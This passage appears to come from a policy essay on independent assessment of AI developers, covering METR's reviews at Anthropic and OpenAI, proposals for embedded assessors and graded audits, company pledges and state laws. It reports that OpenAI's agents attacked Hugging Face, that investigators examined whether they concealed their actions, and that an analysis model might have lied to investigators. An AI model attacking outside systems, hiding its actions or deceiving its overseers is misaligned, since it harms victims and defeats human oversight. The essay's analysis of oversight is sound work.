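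This is good evidence that access can reveal faults that outside testing would miss. It does not show how many faults remained, because one person examined only part of one company's monitoring. There were only tentative plans for another review, and METR's public account describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix something.

An Anthropic employee proposed the review, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report combined the review's findings with answers that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave to a detailed questionnaire. The companies could not veto the report, whereas METR had needed a company's approval to publish some earlier evaluations. Even so, METR warned that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

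### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms of the agreement, which the parties reached on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

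They planned a visit of two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. The extra time made a large difference. At first they had about 285 transcripts of what the agents had done, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had stopped on the planned date, they would have seen roughly a fifth of the transcripts:

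285 / 1,300 = 22%

The investigators could not send questions to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made serious mistakes, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying to its investigators but could not rule it out. Using a competitor's model might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let another company's system process its confidential records.

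The agreed scope was limited to seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI had requested one of the seven, which was whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded earlier incidents, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. Those are among the main issues in California's lawsuit, so METR's report can help a court understand the attack but not decide whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

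OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The commenter suggested that, if companies would not agree, legislators should consider making investigations compulsory after sufficiently severe incidents.

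METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Its dependence on developers for access probably mattered more than the credits. METR acknowledged that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this concern affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

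METR has asked for deeper access in future cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to search training data for similar incidents and would like experiments in which researchers remove part of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. Such work could help explain why a model attacked someone, which the six-day investigation at OpenAI could not do.

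### How to design an assessment

Charnock and colleagues discuss seven choices that a company and its assessors have to make: scope, access, duration, timing, terms, publication and escalation.

The recommended minimum scope covers how a company monitors and restricts its internal agents, and whether its models behave as their developers intend. Later assessments could examine how well the company protects its models from theft, or whether it is keeping a promise to slow down development.

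Within that scope, assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refuses a request should have to give a specific reason. Companies may object that assessors will learn trade secrets, sometimes by accident in a corridor or a meeting. The proposed remedies include company-owned laptops, limits on taking notes away, and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. Similarly, lawyers in US patent cases may examine an opponent's source code on a secured computer without taking copies. An assessor under a waiting period might be less of a risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor.

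Security is part of the case for having assessors work on site. Remote testers need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might gain access to the model. A company can more closely supervise assessors who use its own equipment on site, although someone still has to vet them.

The assessors could stay for a fixed period, until they have met agreed criteria, or permanently. A fixed period is easier to plan but can end while an important question is still open. Charnock and colleagues prefer permanent teams because AI companies change their systems quickly. American regulators already keep examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and they keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

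Assessors who work beside the same company staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the assessors, or having colleagues outside the company review their findings, would reduce this risk. But rotation requires more qualified people, and there are already too few.

Where a permanent team is not possible, the timing of reviews matters more. A company that schedules its own reviews can hold them when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits are more likely to show ordinary practice, as they do in food and drug manufacturing, but it is difficult to arrange vetting and access to secure systems at short notice.

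The company and its assessors should agree on terms before work begins. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The company should promise not to sue the assessors for work within the agreed scope.

They recommend publishing a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details, but it could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The assessors would say whether the removals affected their conclusions, and the company would then publish a plan for responding. A weaker option is an exit clause that lets a company cancel publication. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would mostly see reports that companies were willing to release.

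A company that agrees to all this takes legal and reputational risks that its competitors can avoid by refusing, which is a reason to apply the same requirement to every large developer.

### Whether a complaint can start an assessment

Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would prompt an investigation. Their examples include a major increase in a model's abilities, a change to its permissions, a serious incident, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. They do not list complaints among these events. The company would have to tell the assessors when one of the events occurred, and the two sides would then decide whether to investigate.

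An outsider's complaint could therefore start an assessment only if the company accepted that the complaint revealed such an event. OpenAI accepted this quickly after the attack on Hugging Face, but a lone researcher with a disputed test result would find it much harder to convince a company.

A simple change would be to let the assessors receive complaints themselves and decide which to pursue. This would be easiest for a permanent team, which would not need a new agreement for each inquiry. In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an assessor with employee-level access could probably have read OpenAI's internal tests and told the public whether they supported the company's position.

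The assessors would still need to screen complaints and keep some time for problems that nobody has reported.

### Whether findings can reach a government

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors first report to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies may have the authority to stop a dangerous practice, but they belong to the company.

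The next step would be a largely unredacted report to a government. The agreement would set in advance how serious a concern must be to trigger a report, which authority would receive it and what must stay secret. Charnock and colleagues consider this a priority for the near future but leave it out of their recommended starting point, because companies may refuse voluntary assessments that could lead to a report to a regulator.

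That concession is realistic, but it leaves out the most important cases, in which a company's managers and board both reject a warning. The assessors can then publish what the agreement allows and hope that an official reads it, but the published version might lack the decisive evidence. METR's private report to OpenAI, for instance, contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI limited the public version to 30.

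A government can sometimes obtain an assessor's records anyway. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California might similarly try to subpoena METR's private report. But a subpoena would not help if the state did not know the assessors had found anything.

An individual assessor could also become a whistleblower. Charnock and colleagues say the agreement should protect assessors from retaliation by the company or their own employer if they report serious dangers to the authorities. Contractual protection may be especially important in California, where the whistleblower laws mainly protect employees, because an embedded assessor is not employed by the company.

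A warning would be more useful to the European Commission, which can compel access to models, than to California's Attorney General, who may be unable to act unless the company has broken a law.

### Graded audits

An earlier proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is closer to financial auditing. It calls for independent auditors to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare developers' practices with the law, the developers' own policies and good industry practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models and data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. This scope is much broader than the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose.

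Each audit would have one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence to place in it:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 gives auditors more internal information and covers the company as a whole. The most advanced developers should reach it soon.
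- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at either level.

The grades would make it harder for a company to present a brief, restricted review as proof that it is safe. They also show how much assessment still needs to improve, since even an honest auditor with good access cannot yet rule out that a company is hiding something important.

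Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. Auditors would combine periodic examinations with automated monitoring, and do extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. As with embedded assessments, a complaint alone would not trigger a review. But Brundage and colleagues would let auditors share the full report with regulators in some cases. They also favour standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

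Beyond disclosure of conflicts of interest, they want researchers to look urgently for ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, much like the board that Raji and colleagues suggested in 2022.

To deal with the shortage of experts, auditors could form consortia or hire specialists from each other, and an accreditation programme could certify people for particular kinds of work. Governments could encourage audits by requiring them from companies that want public contracts. Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations might gain work from the proposal. This is a reason to have the auditors supervised, which the paper also proposes.

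### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September 2026 to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment.

Anthropic acted on its promise on 15 October by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

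METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into one of a few predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. These terms are much stronger than those the investigators had at OpenAI in August.

METR is so far the only organisation with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier before they take its silence as a good sign.

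Six assessors may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the assessors would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. An AI company changes its systems far more often than a nuclear plant, where two inspectors may be enough for day-to-day monitoring. Krell suggested adding assessors as models become more capable. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. More organisations would bring more expertise, though a consulting firm would have to disclose any other business it does with AI companies.

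Two METR reports published on 5 November show the benefits of deep access and the limits on what readers may see. One drew on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An outsider could hardly have made that estimate, because it used results from unreleased Anthropic models.

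Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate too. The second reason is serious, because a report about a danger should not make it worse, but it could also justify hiding almost anything about how a company trains its models. McCandlish said this project had begun well before the embedded team and was separate from it, so the reports don't yet show how the October terms work in practice.

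OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House accord on independent evaluation. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by hiring a weak auditor or ignoring a strong one. Its reported terms give outsiders no way to demand a review.

### What state laws require or propose

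Illinois goes further with SB 315. From 2028, a large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether it has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The company can no longer decide whether to be audited, but it still chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit, so the auditor may hope to be hired again the following year.

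An annual audit is also a poor way to answer a complaint. Someone who reported a danger a month after one audit might wait 11 months for the next, and the duty as quoted does not require an extra review after a complaint. The auditor checks compliance with the law, and that check may not reveal a dangerous practice that the company's framework permits.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would let the public report misconduct by an auditor. Such a report could expose a careless or biased audit, but it would not start an examination of the AI company. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, so the scheme would provide no way to handle complaints about developers that did not take part.

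| | Is it compulsory? | Who picks the assessor? | Who pays? | Can a complaint trigger a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | No | Anthropic | METR relies on donations; Anthropic provides equipment and access | No announced procedure |
| OpenAI's commitment | No | Presumably OpenAI | Unclear | No announced procedure |
| White House accord | No | Presumably each company | Presumably each company | No reported procedure |
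| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, annually from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer | Not under the annual audit duty |
| California AB 1405, as proposed | Enrolment for auditors, not audits of developers | Whoever commissions the audit | Presumably whoever commissions the audit | No, but the public could report an auditor |
| California SB 813, as proposed | No | The developer, from organisations the state has approved | Presumably the developer | No, if the developer has not joined |
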